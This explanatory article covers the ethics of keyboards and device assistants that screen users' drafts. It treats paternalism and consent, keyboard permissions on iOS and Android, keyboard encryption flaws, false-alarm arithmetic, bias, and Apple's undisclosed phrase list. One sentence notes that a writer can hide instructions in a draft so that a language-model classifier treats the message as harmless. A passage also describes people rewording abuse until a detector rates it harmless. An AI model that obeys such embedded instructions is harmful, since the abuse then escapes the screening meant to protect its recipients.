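# Paternalism and consent in system-wide AI that screens everything a user writes

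## What system-wide screening is, and what paternalism and consent mean

System-wide screening means that the keyboard, the operating system or a device assistant automatically checks what a person writes in any app. Spelling correction is a familiar and mostly welcome form of it. Newer software also estimates whether a draft is rude, threatening or risky for its author, and it can respond before anyone else has seen the text. Some people have writing software of this kind without realising it. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide that the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) last reviewed in August 2026, notes that AI features may sit in an app, an add-on or the operating system. One of its examples is Grammarly, a grammar checker that slowly became a tool that collects and stores much of what people type while using it. Long-standing users may not have noticed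 the change.

The ethical debate about screening centers on paternalism and consent. Paternalism is interfering with someone's choice without their consent, for their own good. If the person consented under the right conditions, the interference is not paternalistic.

### One angry message, from keyboard to platform

Suppose Maria has just learned that her brother told their parents about her debts. She opens a chat app and types, "You lying bastard. Never speak to me again."

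Maria's letters pass through the keyboard first, before the chat app has any text to show. The keyboard's predictive text (the next words or completions it offers) may leave out "bastard", however likely that word is to come next. Its autocorrect may also replace a swearword with something milder. The iPhone's autocorrect used to change a common expletive to "ducking", and Fortune (2023) reported Apple's announcement that it would end this substitution. Next, a writing assistant in the operating system can offer a calmer version of Maria's whole message, and it can do the same in her email and notes.

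If Maria gives up on the chat and posts her message on a social network instead, the company that runs the network applies its own rules. Most of this moderation happens after publication, when her brother may already have read the post. Some networks also step in earlier, as Twitter did with a prompt that asked people to reconsider offensive posts. But a network checks only what people write on it, and the company often can't check private chats because end-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message.

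In *Key to Kindness*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) built an experimental keyboard that checks drafts for abusive language. They chose a keyboard because it does not depend on any one platform, so the same check could run in a simulated Twitter thread and a simulated WhatsApp chat. In one version, the software analysed the draft again after every typed word.

Checks during typing worried people more in Warner and colleagues' study because they also covered "phantom messages", which some participants typed to let off steam and never sent. This concern has little to do with abuse. If Maria deletes her outburst and writes "Can we talk?", her brother and the chat company receive only the second version, but the keyboard has already checked the first.

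### The range of interventions

The company that designed the software can have it respond to a flagged draft in several ways. The table lists these responses from weakest to strongest, where a stronger response leaves less of the decision to Maria.

| Intervention | What happens to Maria's draft | What she can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a suggestion | The keyboard does not offer the insult as a next word | Type the word herself |
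| Proposing other words | An assistant offers "I'm really hurt by what you did" | Ignore the offer |
| Warning | A notice appears saying that the message may cause offence | Send the message at once |
| Delaying | The send button stops working for half a minute | Wait, then send the same words |
| Blocking | The software refuses to let the message go out as written | Reword it, or find another device |
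| Reporting to someone else | A parent, an employer, a company or the police receives the text or an alert | Perhaps send it, but no longer decide who knows about it |

Real products do not always fit into one row. On the iPhone, Apple's undisclosed list of phrases mostly works by withholding, but typing letter by letter always works, according to Swipeblocked, a website that decodes the list. Autocorrect falls between proposing and blocking. It replaces the word first and leaves Maria to notice the change and undo it, which takes her more effort than ignoring a suggestion. A tool that only offers alternatives is gentler. *Apple Testing AI-Powered 'Alternative Words' Feature for iPhone Keyboard* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes one that Apple was reportedly testing in April 2026.

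Friction is a deliberate delay or extra step before a user can send a message. It begins when a system goes from warning users to delaying them. Warner and colleagues tested both approaches. Some participants saw only a banner above the keys and could keep typing, while others could not use the keyboard, or the send button, for 30 seconds.

Reporting belongs at the far end, even though it may leave the draft unchanged, because Maria can wait out a delay and can often get around a block, but she cannot take back a report. The best-known proposals of this kind involve client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's own device before encryption or after decryption. Researchers have studied it mainly as a way to find images of child sexual abuse. Warner and colleagues observe that most objections to it concern passing results to third parties such as platforms or the police. Their own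 design sent no such reports.

### Paternalism and the harm principle

Which of these interventions count as paternalism depends on the definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting something if:

1. the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
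2. X does it without Y's consent;
3. X does it only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

Maria's phone would meet all three conditions if it blocked her message, without anyone having asked her beforehand, because its maker believed she would be happier tomorrow if she didn't send it.

Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest. Lying to someone interferes with their autonomy, and so does withholding information they have a right to. In his view, a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with any smoker's liberty. By the same reasoning, a notice that Maria can dismiss may not be paternalism. The second condition, that the person has not consented, can be met without acting against her will. For example, a writer who does not know that her keyboard leaves out certain words has neither consented nor refused.

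John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), is the classic statement of the case against paternalism. Mill held that society may exercise power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good, physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant". Other people may reason or plead with him, or press unwanted advice on him, so long as he remains the final judge. Mill excluded children from the principle. He applied it to public opinion as well as government, since he counted both social pressure and legal penalties as coercion.

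If Maria's draft had threatened to break her brother's arm, the principle would allow someone to stop the message to protect him. If she were about to tell all her friends how much money she owes, it would allow only advice. The insult she actually typed is harder to classify. Mill accepted that an act can hurt others without violating their rights, and he thought public disapproval could fairly punish such an act where the law could not. He also saw that speech is hard to count among the things that concern only the speaker, but he protected the expression of opinions because he considered it practically inseparable from freedom of thought.

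### Soft, hard and libertarian paternalism

Mill's principle assumes that the person knows what he is doing. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, distinguished soft paternalism, which interferes only where a choice may not be informed or voluntary, from hard paternalism, which interferes even with informed and voluntary choices. He rejected hard paternalism as a basis for criminal law and accepted the soft kind, although he preferred to call himself a soft antipaternalist.

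The philosopher Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, lists what can make a choice less than fully voluntary on Feinberg's account:

- coercion or duress;
- a mistake about a relevant fact;
- an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking;
- faulty reasoning;
- a lack of careful thought.

A choice doesn't have to be perfect in all these respects. How voluntary it must be depends on how large the possible harm is and whether the person could reverse it.

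A stranger posing as Maria's bank asks for her password, and she types it into a reply. If software holds the reply long enough to tell her that the number does not belong to her bank, that is soft paternalism, because she is acting on a mistake. If she reads and understands the notice and still wants to send the password, only a hard paternalist would keep blocking her. Mill gives a similar example, in which a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's retelling, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. In his article "Legal Paternalism", Feinberg allowed such "temporary intervention" where it is necessary to establish whether a choice is voluntary, in a passage quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*.

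Anger is one of the emotional states that could bring Maria's original message under soft paternalism. A soft paternalist may hold the message because she is too furious to think, but not merely because she is likely to regret sending it tomorrow. Product designers can easily confuse these two reasons. Arneson explains that voluntariness concerns the quality of a choice at the moment it is made, and that the chance a person will later welcome the interference does not make it any softer.

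Sometimes "paternalism" covers much milder things. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) called a policy paternalistic if it tries to make people better off by influencing their choices. The paper's version is libertarian because it blocks nothing and people remain free to opt out. Its usual tool is the nudge, which Sunstein and Thaler later defined as any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing the economic incentives. For example, a phone might ask "Read this again before sending?" whenever a draft looks heated, with the feature on by default and easy to turn off in the settings.

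Sunstein and Thaler would call that reminder paternalistic if its purpose is to help Maria. Dworkin probably would not, because it hardly interferes with her liberty. He remarks that replacing "paternalism" with "benevolence" in Sunstein and Thaler's definition would lose nothing important. People may therefore agree on everything a keyboard does and still disagree about whether it is paternalistic, because they define the word differently.

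### Three aims that products mix

All these definitions of paternalism require the interference to be for the good of the person whose choice it affects. Screening is therefore paternalistic only when it protects the writer, for example from a scam, from a post she will regret or from harming herself. It often has other purposes. It can protect other people from abuse and threats. Stopping a threat falls under Mill's harm principle, and Sunstein and Thaler use a separate term, libertarian benevolence, for defaults that serve vulnerable third parties. Screening can also protect the reputation of the company that makes the software, which may not want its product seen putting slurs into people's messages. That is ordinary business self-interest, which none of these concepts covers.

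The wording on the screen seldom shows whether the screening is meant to protect the user or someone else. The notice in Warner and colleagues' keyboard told people that their message "may be considered inappropriate". On Maria's phone, that notice could be meant to save her from a family rift or to save her brother from an insult. Apple's public explanation of its keyboard is just as unclear. *Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing* (2026), a news item by the anoni.net community, reports that the company told Reuters it sets up the keyboard to avoid suggestions that might be inappropriate or offensive. The reported explanation doesn't specify who might be offended or who might be harmed.

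Whose agreement would remove the reason for interfering depends on whom or what the interference is meant to protect. If the aim is to protect Maria, her informed request to be left alone is enough, except to a hard paternalist. If the aim is to protect her brother, her agreement is irrelevant, but his may count, for example if the two of them have cheerfully sworn at each other for thirty years. Mill thought effects on other people were not society's business if those people had freely consented to them. If the aim is to protect the company's reputation, neither sibling's agreement removes the reason for interfering.

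Many features will have more than one aim. Dworkin's third condition includes the words "only because", and he asks whether that is too strict when reasons are mixed. For screening, it is usually clearer to assess each aim separately than to argue about one label for the whole feature.

### Valid consent

Consent is valid when it is free, informed and specific, and the person can withdraw it. These conditions come from both ethics and law. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), a paper on consent for voice assistants, starts from a very similar list in research on human-computer interaction and adds that consent should not be burdensome. It then matches each item to a provision of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

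The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that issues guidance on the GDPR, says in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that consent is free only if the person has a real choice and can refuse without suffering for it. A photo-editing app that will not open until the user accepts location tracking for advertising fails this test. A keyboard that will not type until Maria accepts tone checking looks much the same, since typing does not require tone checking. The EDPB also doubts that employees can usually consent freely to monitoring by an employer.

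The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short guide for organisations, explains the other conditions for consent. For her consent to be informed, Maria must learn before she agrees who will process her data, what kind of data it is, why they will process it, and that she may withdraw. For it to be specific, the request must list each purpose separately, so that she can accept spelling correction and refuse a check for rudeness. A phrase such as "improving user experience" is too vague. Withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, so if she consented with one tap, she must not have to go through five menus to withdraw.

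The GDPR also lists four elements, but its fourth is that consent must be unambiguous. The GDPR covers withdrawal in a separate rule. Unambiguous consent requires a clear affirmative action, so silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count.

Consent under the GDPR also differs from the consent in Dworkin's second condition because it concerns the processing of personal data, not interference with a choice. Maria could knowingly allow her phone to analyse every draft for spelling and tone without agreeing that it may hold back a message to her brother.

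## How the software reads text and decides that it is harmful

To flag Maria's message to her brother, software has to obtain the text, analyse it on her phone or a company's server, and decide whether it is harmful. What the software can access and where it runs determine how much of her writing Maria exposes. How often it wrongly flags her depends on its method of deciding and on how rarely she writes anything abusive.

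### What a keyboard can read

If Maria installs another company's keyboard on her iPhone and turns it on in the settings, it replaces Apple's keyboard in almost every app. Apple's *Creating a custom keyboard*, its current guide for developers, explains that such a keyboard runs separately from the app and can reach the text box only through an intermediary. The intermediary lets it insert and delete text, read whatever the user has selected and read some of the text around the cursor. So if Maria pastes in a paragraph or reopens a half-written email, the keyboard may receive part of that text as well as the keys she presses, though sometimes only the last couple of sentences.

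By default, iOS runs the keyboard in a sandbox that keeps it from passing on typing data over the network or by other routes, according to Apple's *Supporting extensions in iOS, iPadOS, macOS, and visionOS*. A developer who needs more can request Full Access, which the user has to approve. According to Apple's *Custom Keyboard*, an older guide that is now archived, the keyboard can then send keystrokes to the developer's server and share storage with its companion app. It can also use the address book and the phone's location if the user permits that.

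Full Access changes where a keyboard can send text but makes little difference to what it can read, because it handles the same keystrokes either way. A keyboard without Full Access could still run a small abuse detector on the phone, within iOS's memory limit, and warn Maria about her message. It could not send its developer any record of the warning.

Apple keeps other companies' keyboards out of some fields. When Maria taps a password box or a phone number field, the system temporarily brings back Apple's keyboard. An app developer can also block outside keyboards throughout an app, as a bank might. These keyboards have no direct access to the microphone either. *Custom keyboard*, a request that a developer posted on Apple's forum, describes a workaround in which the companion app keeps a microphone session open in the background so that people can dictate without switching apps. The developer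 argues that users would have more control if a keyboard could turn the microphone on for one dictation at a time.

Android gives keyboards more freedom. Android Developers' *InputMethodManager*, part of Google's reference documentation, warns that keyboards can "monitor everything the user enters". Google's protections mainly control which keyboard is running. Users have to enable a new keyboard in the settings before switching to it, an ordinary app cannot switch keyboards on its own, and no keyboard can interact with a text field while the screen is off.

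Android has no counterpart to Full Access. Zeltser's *Security of Third-Party Keyboard Apps on Mobile Devices* explains that Android grants network access automatically at installation if the developer has declared it. When the user enables a keyboard, Android warns her that the keyboard may be able to collect all the text she types, including passwords and credit card numbers.

An Android keyboard also receives information about where Maria is typing. When she taps a text box, the system passes the keyboard a description that, according to Android Developers' *EditorInfo*, includes the name of the app, the type of field, any hint shown in the empty box and the text around the cursor. Android Developers' *InputConnection* documents how the keyboard can also request the field's current text and then receive updates whenever it changes. A developer could use this information to apply different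 standards in a dating app and a work email.

Android lets people use outside keyboards in password fields. The system reports to the keyboard that the field is for a password, and Android Developers ask keyboard makers to offer enough characters for people to type one. Zeltser points out that password managers avoid the problem on both systems because they fill in the login without using the keyboard. An Android app can also request that the keyboard not learn from what the user types, for instance in a private browsing window, but Google warns developers that this is "not a guarantee" because some keyboards may ignore it. A newer setting lets an app opt out of AI tools that replace the user's text, but neither setting stops the keyboard from reading the draft.

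| | iPhone keyboard without Full Access | iPhone keyboard with Full Access | Android keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text it receives | Typing and some text around the cursor | The same | Typing and the text in the field |
| Sending text to a server | Blocked | Possible | Possible if the developer declared network access |
| Password fields | Apple's keyboard takes over | Apple's keyboard takes over | The keyboard stays active |

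### What device assistants can read

Restrictions on third-party keyboards do not bind the company that makes the operating system. In September 2026, Apple launched a beta version of a new assistant called Siri AI. Its features include awareness of what is on the screen and the ability to act within apps, according to *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context, Onscreen Awareness* (iClarified, 2026). The new system also includes Write with Siri (Viticci, *iOS and iPadOS 27*, 2026). The assistant can use a person's messages and emails to answer questions, according to *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* (Ahmed, 2026), which adds that this may be less invasive than it first sounds. In July, *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported that a test version could draw on other companies' apps. Users can restrict some of this access,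 and the EFF published instructions within days of the launch (Klosowski, *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, 2026).

Google is moving the same way. *Gemini Wants To Take Over Your Android Phone* (Kashif, 2026) describes Gemini Intelligence, Google's new Android system, as software that would carry out tasks across a user's apps on its own. By November it was reaching more phones, including the Pixel 10 and a Motorola model, according to Google's announcement, *Gemini Intelligence* (Thirumalai, 2026).

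An assistant that uses this kind of access to search Maria's messages for a flight number is not yet screening them, because it doesn't judge her tone. After an update, though, the same assistant could also check her drafts for insults, without Maria having to install a keyboard or grant Full Access. It would then matter a lot whether the assistant reads the screen all the time or only when she calls on it.

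### On the phone or in the cloud

On-device processing analyzes text on the phone or computer without sending it to a server. Cloud processing sends the text to a company's computers, which can run much larger models. Many features now combine the two. Zeltser reports that Apple handles predictive text and autocorrect on the phone, while its AI features can pass larger jobs to a service called Private Cloud Compute. On some Pixel phones, a small Google model suggests replies in Gboard, Google's keyboard, without using a server.

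Other companies' AI keyboards usually depend on the cloud. Once Grammarly's iPhone keyboard has Full Access, it sends text from the field to the company's servers for grammar checks and rewrites. CleverType, a keyboard that changes the tone of messages, sends text to hosted language models such as ChatGPT, although its privacy policy excludes password fields. Zeltser observes that people who refuse the data transfer with keyboards like these generally lose the feature.

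On-device processing leaves some privacy questions open, because a phone can analyse a draft locally and then send only the verdict elsewhere. The recipient still learns that the software judged a user's draft abusive, and when the user wrote it. If the tool reports people, the verdict may be more damaging than the text.

### The Citizen Lab study of Chinese keyboards

Chinese keyboard apps show how poorly text can be protected on its way to the server. Chinese has tens of thousands of characters, so most people in mainland China type the sound of a word in Latin letters, a method called pinyin, and choose among the characters that the keyboard predicts. Many keyboards improve these predictions by sending the letters to a server with a more powerful model. *The not-so-silent type* (Knockel, Wang and Reichert, 2024), a study from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, tested how well the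 apps protect that traffic. It covered keyboards from nine companies: Baidu, Honor, Huawei, iFlytek, OPPO, Samsung, Tencent, Vivo and Xiaomi. The researchers reverse-engineered the apps, switched on the cloud features, recorded what the apps sent and tried to read it.

They succeeded with at least one app from every company except Huawei. An attacker could exploit most of the vulnerable apps just by listening to network traffic. Samsung's keyboard did not encrypt keystrokes at all. Most of the others used home-made encryption with only symmetric cryptography, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts a message. If the app contains that key, or the means of generating it, anyone with a copy of the app can try to work it out. Asymmetric cryptography avoids this problem because the phone can encrypt a message with a public key, and only the server's private key can decrypt it.

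Knockel and colleagues estimated that these flaws, together with those found in an earlier Citizen Lab study of Sogou, another Chinese keyboard, could have let eavesdroppers read the typing of up to one billion people. The estimate is based largely on market share. Around a billion people use third-party keyboards in China, and Sogou, Baidu and iFlytek make up over 95% of that market. Nobody knows how many people were actually spied on, although the researchers thought that intelligence services might have found the flaws first. End-to-end encryption did not protect these users, because the keyboard sent what they typed before the chat app could encrypt it.

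Most of the companies repaired their apps after the researchers contacted them. Citizen Lab's *Chinese Keyboard App Vulnerabilities Explained* reports that, as of 1 April 2024, the researchers could still decrypt keystrokes only from the keyboard preinstalled on Honor phones and from Tencent's QQ Pinyin. Baidu had fixed its most serious flaws but left weaknesses in its encryption. These repairs stop outsiders from reading users' keystrokes, but the companies that run the servers can still read them. The study did not examine that risk because others had already documented it.

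A company can also expose data it has already collected. Zeltser cites the breach of ai.type, a keyboard app whose maker kept users' details in an unsecured database. The details included names, phone numbers, locations, address book contacts and lists of installed apps.

In 2024, Citizen Lab advised people at particular risk to consider Gboard or Apple's default keyboard because neither sent keystrokes off the device for prediction. Google has since added cloud AI features to Gboard, according to Zeltser, so users now have to check where each feature runs as well as which keyboard they have.

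### What federated learning sends from Gboard

Gboard can also improve its predictions from people's typing without collecting the typing itself. The method is federated learning. Google's server sends the current prediction model to a large number of phones. Each phone adjusts its copy to fit the words its owner has typed, typically while it is idle and charging, and sends back only the adjustments, which are long lists of numbers. The server averages them and adds the result to the shared model. In its basic form the calculation is:

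new model = old model + the sum over all phones k of (nₖ / n) × Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the adjustment from phone k, nₖ is the number of training examples on that phone, and n is the total across all phones. If Maria's phone held 200 of the 100,000 examples, her adjustment would have a weight of 0.2% in the average.

The adjustments still depend on what the phone's owner wrote, so someone who obtained them from a single phone might work out some of that text. Engineers can reduce this risk by combining the adjustments so that the server can read only the total, by limiting the influence of any one phone, and by adding random noise.

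Federated learning is better suited to predictive text than to abuse detection. A phone can check its prediction of a user's next word against the word the user then types, but it cannot use later typing to check whether a message was abusive. A developer who wants to train an abuse detector therefore needs people to label examples, and those people decide what counts as abuse.

### Word lists, classifiers and written policies

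The simplest detector compares each word with a list of unwanted ones, which takes almost no computing power and works on any phone. Apple's keyboard uses such a list to decide which suggestions to withhold. Word lists are predictable, but they don't account for meaning. A list containing "bastard" flags both Maria's insult and "Dad called me a bastard and I can't stop crying". It misses "I hope you don't wake up tomorrow" because each word is harmless on its own. If the software also searches for listed words inside longer ones, it will flag harmless words. Engineers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name set off early internet filters.

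A classifier is a model that developers train on many examples labeled by people. It gives each new text a toxicity score, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely people are to see the text as rude or abusive. The developer then chooses a threshold, and the software flags any text that scores above it. Suppose a classifier gives Maria's outburst 0.93, "You're late again, how typical" 0.55, and "Can we talk?" 0.02. With a threshold of 0.9, the software flags only the outburst. With a threshold of 0.5, it also flags the complaint about lateness. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless grumbling.

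People easily misread the score as a measure of severity. A crude insult may score 0.95 because nearly everyone would call it rude, while a threat that only the recipient would understand may score 0.3. A product that reserves its strongest response for the highest scores may therefore penalize swearing most heavily.

In the newest approach, the developer gives a language model a written policy, such as "Flag threats and insults aimed at the recipient. Do not flag swearing in general, or insults that the writer is quoting." The model processes the draft with this policy and returns a decision, often with a reason. The developer can change the rule by editing a sentence, whereas a classifier would usually need new examples and more training. A language model can also consider the surrounding conversation if the software supplies it, and it should handle the message about Dad better than a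 word list would.

A written policy still leaves gaps. The one above does not settle whether an insult to the recipient's wife counts as "aimed at the recipient", so the model has to decide, perhaps differently from one day to the next. Large models are also slow or impossible to run on many phones, so this method often exposes drafts by sending them to the cloud. And because the draft goes into the model as text, a writer can hide instructions in it, such as a request to treat the whole message as harmless. A developer could save time and data by having a small classifier on the phone pass only doubtful drafts to a larger model, but abuse that the classifier misses would never reach the larger model.

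### Why half-typed sentences mislead the software

All these methods do worse when the software checks during typing, because the words that would correct a misreading have not been written yet. "I'm going to kill" looks like a threat until Maria finishes it with "the lights and go to bed". A partly typed word can also mislead, since the first three letters of "assignment" spell a rude word. Developers also usually train the classifier on finished messages, so its training data contains few fragments.

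Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, because each check is another chance to be wrong. If each check of a harmless message has a probability p of raising a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per check and 40 checks, one for each letter of a short message, that is about 3.9%. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring checks cover almost the same text and tend to be right or wrong together, but it would still be higher than the rate for one check at the end.

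The software could wait to check a message until the writer has finished, but a keyboard cannot always detect when that is. Android indicates to the keyboard whether its action key will send the message, according to the Android Developers documentation. In many chat apps, however, people tap the app's own send button, and the keyboard may detect this only when the text box empties, after the message has been sent. A developer can instead have the software wait for a pause of a second or two. That gives the writer time to complete a sentence, but a fast typist may send the message before the check begins.

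### What the draft does not contain

A complete message can be just as misleading if its meaning depends on who is reading it. In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) explored this through four online workshops with eighteen people: researchers in human-computer interaction, experts on cyberbullying and online hate, moderators of online communities, and people who regretted sending harmful messages. The participants designed an imaginary phone keyboard with a built-in toxicity detector and discussed what might go wrong.

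Nobody in these workshops used a working version of the keyboard, so the study collects problems that informed people expected and cannot show how often they occur. The discussions took place between December 2021 and January 2022, when participants were thinking of older classifiers. Even a much better model would have difficulty with many of their examples, because the text doesn't contain the information it needs.

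Friendship was the clearest case. One expert pointed out that a friend may not mind being called a "bitch", while the same word would hurt a stranger much more. Moderators said that members of an LGBT+ forum may need to be free to use harsh language with one another, since this humour builds solidarity, but they immediately saw that the same allowance would also suit a forum of white supremacists. Even if Maria and her brother often swear at each other in fun, no one could tell from the words "You lying bastard" alone whether tonight's message is also meant in fun.

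The number of senders matters too. A moderator described how hundreds of people can each send the same person a few messages that are not hateful individually but together do great harm. Software that examines one writer's draft cannot detect this. Other participants thought the same words were worse in a public post than in a private message, because a post might recruit others. An Android keyboard can detect which app is open, but that may not show whether Maria is posting to everyone or writing to one friend.

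Some disagreements would remain even if the software had complete information about the situation. One expert objected to treating "men are trash" and "women are trash" alike, since only the second recalls centuries of misogyny. Someone else might want the same rule for both. A more accurate detector cannot resolve that disagreement, because it is about which standard to apply.

More information would help with the friendship problem. A device assistant with access to years of messages might recognise a family joke that a keyboard would flag. But it would first have to process those messages, including everything Maria's brother wrote, so reducing false alarms for her could mean more analysis of them both.

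### Why most flags can be wrong

A false positive is harmless text that the software flags as harmful. How often people encounter one depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all messages that are actually harmful. The figures in the following example are hypothetical.

Maria sends 50 messages a day, and 0.5% of them are harmful, or one every four days. The software flags 90% of the harmful messages and 2% of the harmless ones. On an average day, it correctly flags 50 × 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.225 messages and wrongly flags 50 × 0.995 × 0.02 = 0.995. Only about 18% of its flags (0.225 out of 1.22) are correct. Over a year, Maria would see roughly 363 false alarms and 82 correct warnings.

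In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The number of messages does not appear in the formula, so it changes how many flags Maria sees but not what share of them are right. The next table uses the same software and 50 messages, and varies only the base rate.

| Base rate | Correct flags a day | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are right |
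|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 0.23 | 1.00 | 18% |
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.99 | 31% |
| 5% | 2.25 | 0.95 | 70% |
| 20% | 9.00 | 0.80 | 92% |

Half the flags are right when the base rate is about 2.2%. Below that, most of them are mistakes.

This makes accuracy figures from tests hard to interpret. Researchers often test detectors on collections with a large share of abusive texts, because they need enough examples to measure detection. If one text in five is abusive, about 92% of the flags raised by the software in the table are correct. On Maria's phone, with the same detection and false positive rates, the figure falls to 18%. Screening every app lowers the figure further, because it adds shopping lists, work emails and search queries, in which abuse is even rarer.

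Even if the software in the original example found every harmful message, the share of correct flags would rise only from 18% to 20%. Cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would instead raise that share to 69% and leave Maria with one false alarm every ten days. A developer who wants people to take the warnings seriously should therefore reduce false alarms first, even if that means missing some abuse.

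An average base rate also hides variation between people and over time. For somebody who never abuses anyone, every flag is wrong. During Maria's quarrel, perhaps one message in five is an insult, and nine flags out of ten would be right. The same software could therefore be a nuisance for most of the year but accurate during a quarrel. If Maria switched the warning on only for messages to her brother, or only late at night, the base rate would be higher than if it checked everything she writes.

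### When errors fall on some groups more than others

The example assumes that the software treats everybody's harmless messages alike. Warner and colleagues cite earlier research showing that errors in content moderation affect some groups more than others, including Black people, trans people, people with mental illness and sex workers. Dialect can be one cause. If the people who label the training examples do not speak a writer's dialect, they may mark a friendly expression as rude, and the classifier will repeat their mistake. Slurs that a group has reclaimed cause similar mistakes.

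Suppose the false positive rate is 2% for most people but 4% for speakers of one dialect, with everything else as before. Those speakers would get two false alarms a day instead of one, and only about 10% of their flags would be right. If they make up 5% of all users, the average false positive rate is 2.1%, and a company that publishes only this average will seem to have no problem. It would need to measure errors separately for each group, on ordinary messages that members of that group write.

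Even a warning that people can ignore may do harm. Warner and colleagues discuss algorithmic conformity, in which people gradually adjust their language to whatever the software accepts. That is the intended result for people who send abuse, but people whose ordinary speech keeps setting off the detector would be giving up a way of talking that never harmed anyone. A warning before sending could also help people by showing them what a platform's moderation might wrongly punish and letting them rephrase it. Participants in the study seldom dwelt on this advantage and were more concerned with how unjust a mistaken warning would feel.

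### How people could misuse the scores

Participants in the workshops described several kinds of people who might send something abusive. Some do not realise that an expression is hurtful and might be glad to learn. Others lash out after a provocation, as Maria did. Some are bored and enjoy the excitement, or perform for an audience. The most extreme are organised groups who intend to do harm. One person can fit different descriptions at different times. The participants expected a keyboard to help mainly people who act out of ignorance or sudden anger, and thought it might backfire with the others.

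The moderators worried most about a visible score, which could reward the behaviour that the detector was designed to discourage. One suggested that somebody who wants to be hateful might take a result of 80% as confirmation. Another imagined people competing to see "who can be the most hateful", and a third expected them to share screenshots.

People could also use the feedback to get around the check. Warner and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers slightly altered abusive text until a detector rated it harmless. A keyboard that reacts to each version would make this easy for users. If a social network used the same detector, an abuser could revise a message on their phone until it was likely to pass the network's moderation. One expert remarked that a frustrated person could more simply send a voice note.

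The warning may change how the recipient interprets a message. If Maria insults her brother and he knows that her phone warns her about insults, he may conclude that she read the warning and meant what she wrote. He could easily be wrong, since the detector might have missed the insult or she might have turned the detector off.

To reduce these risks, Warner and colleagues suggest showing only whether a message was flagged, without a percentage, and calling it "inappropriate" rather than "toxic". This leaves users without a high score to show off, but it also gives honest users less information. The notice would not tell Maria why the software flagged her message or whether it was a close call.

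The researchers see a similar conflict in letting users correct the detector. Corrections could teach it about local humour and dialect, but an organised group could submit false ones and make it less accurate for everyone. Separate models for individuals or communities would limit the damage. A support forum for abuse survivors could then train its model not to flag their accounts of violence, but a racist forum could also train its model to treat slurs as normal.

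## How suggestions and rewrites steer what people write

A keyboard can change Maria's message without warning her or holding it back. Its suggestions may leave out the word she was about to pick, or an assistant may offer a sentence she had not thought of. The iPhone keyboard leaves out some words based on a list that Apple has never published.

### Apple's undisclosed phrase list

Derik Kauffman, an independent researcher, published the list on his site Swipeblocked on 6 November 2026. Reuters reported it the same day, in a story The Jerusalem Post carried as *Apple's predictive text restrictions include political terms*. In September, Kauffman had noticed that swipe typing, which means sliding a finger across the letters instead of tapping them, had trouble with "white man" but not "black man". He searched for the reason with two AI coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude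 Code, and found the list in data files deep in the operating system. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Reuters that he had independently recovered a nearly identical list.

Predictive text never offers a listed phrase, even when it is the obvious continuation. Swipe typing produces only a few listed phrases, such as "make America great again". Users can still type any of them letter by letter.

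People who swipe can get a wrong word rather than just a missing suggestion, because the keyboard has to put something in the text box. When Reuters tried "United Ireland", it often got "United Iceland", and "Sleepy Joe" came out as "Sleepy hope". The keyboard can also change a word that is already there. In a demonstration on Swipeblocked, swiping "conspiracy" after "left wing" turns "wing" into "wrong". A writer who doesn't notice will send something she didn't mean, and she will probably assume the mistake was hers.

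By Kauffman's count, the English list grew from about 1,700 entries in 2020 to 4,513 by iOS 27.0. Apple keeps similar lists for 27 other languages and scripts. Kauffman told Reuters that a conservative estimate for all of them would be about 100,000 words and phrases, excluding Chinese characters. In *Full list*, he calls his published lists a lower bound because he left out entries he could not decode. Apple has not confirmed any of these figures.

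A separate set of labels covers single words. According to *Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing*, which draws on Kauffman's analysis of iOS 26.3, the keyboard never suggests a word labelled offensive, but it will suggest a word labelled vulgar once the user has typed it three times. If "bastard" is labelled vulgar, Maria could get her phone to suggest it by typing it three times, but she has no comparable way to get it to suggest a listed phrase.

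Apple's keyboard was leaving words out of its suggestions long before Kauffman found the phrase list. Techlicious describes an earlier analysis by The Daily Beast, which found more than 14,000 words that the iPhone would not suggest as corrections. Most were obscure, such as "nephrotoxin", and others were swearwords, but they also included "abortion", "rape" and "suicide", which someone may misspell while asking for help.

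### How the keyboard recognises a listed phrase

The check runs on the phone, just before the keyboard shows a candidate word. Suppose Maria has typed "We want a united" and the keyboard is considering "Ireland". It takes the sequences of two to six words that "Ireland" would complete, such as "united Ireland" and "a united Ireland", and compares each with the list. If any matches, the keyboard doesn't suggest "Ireland".

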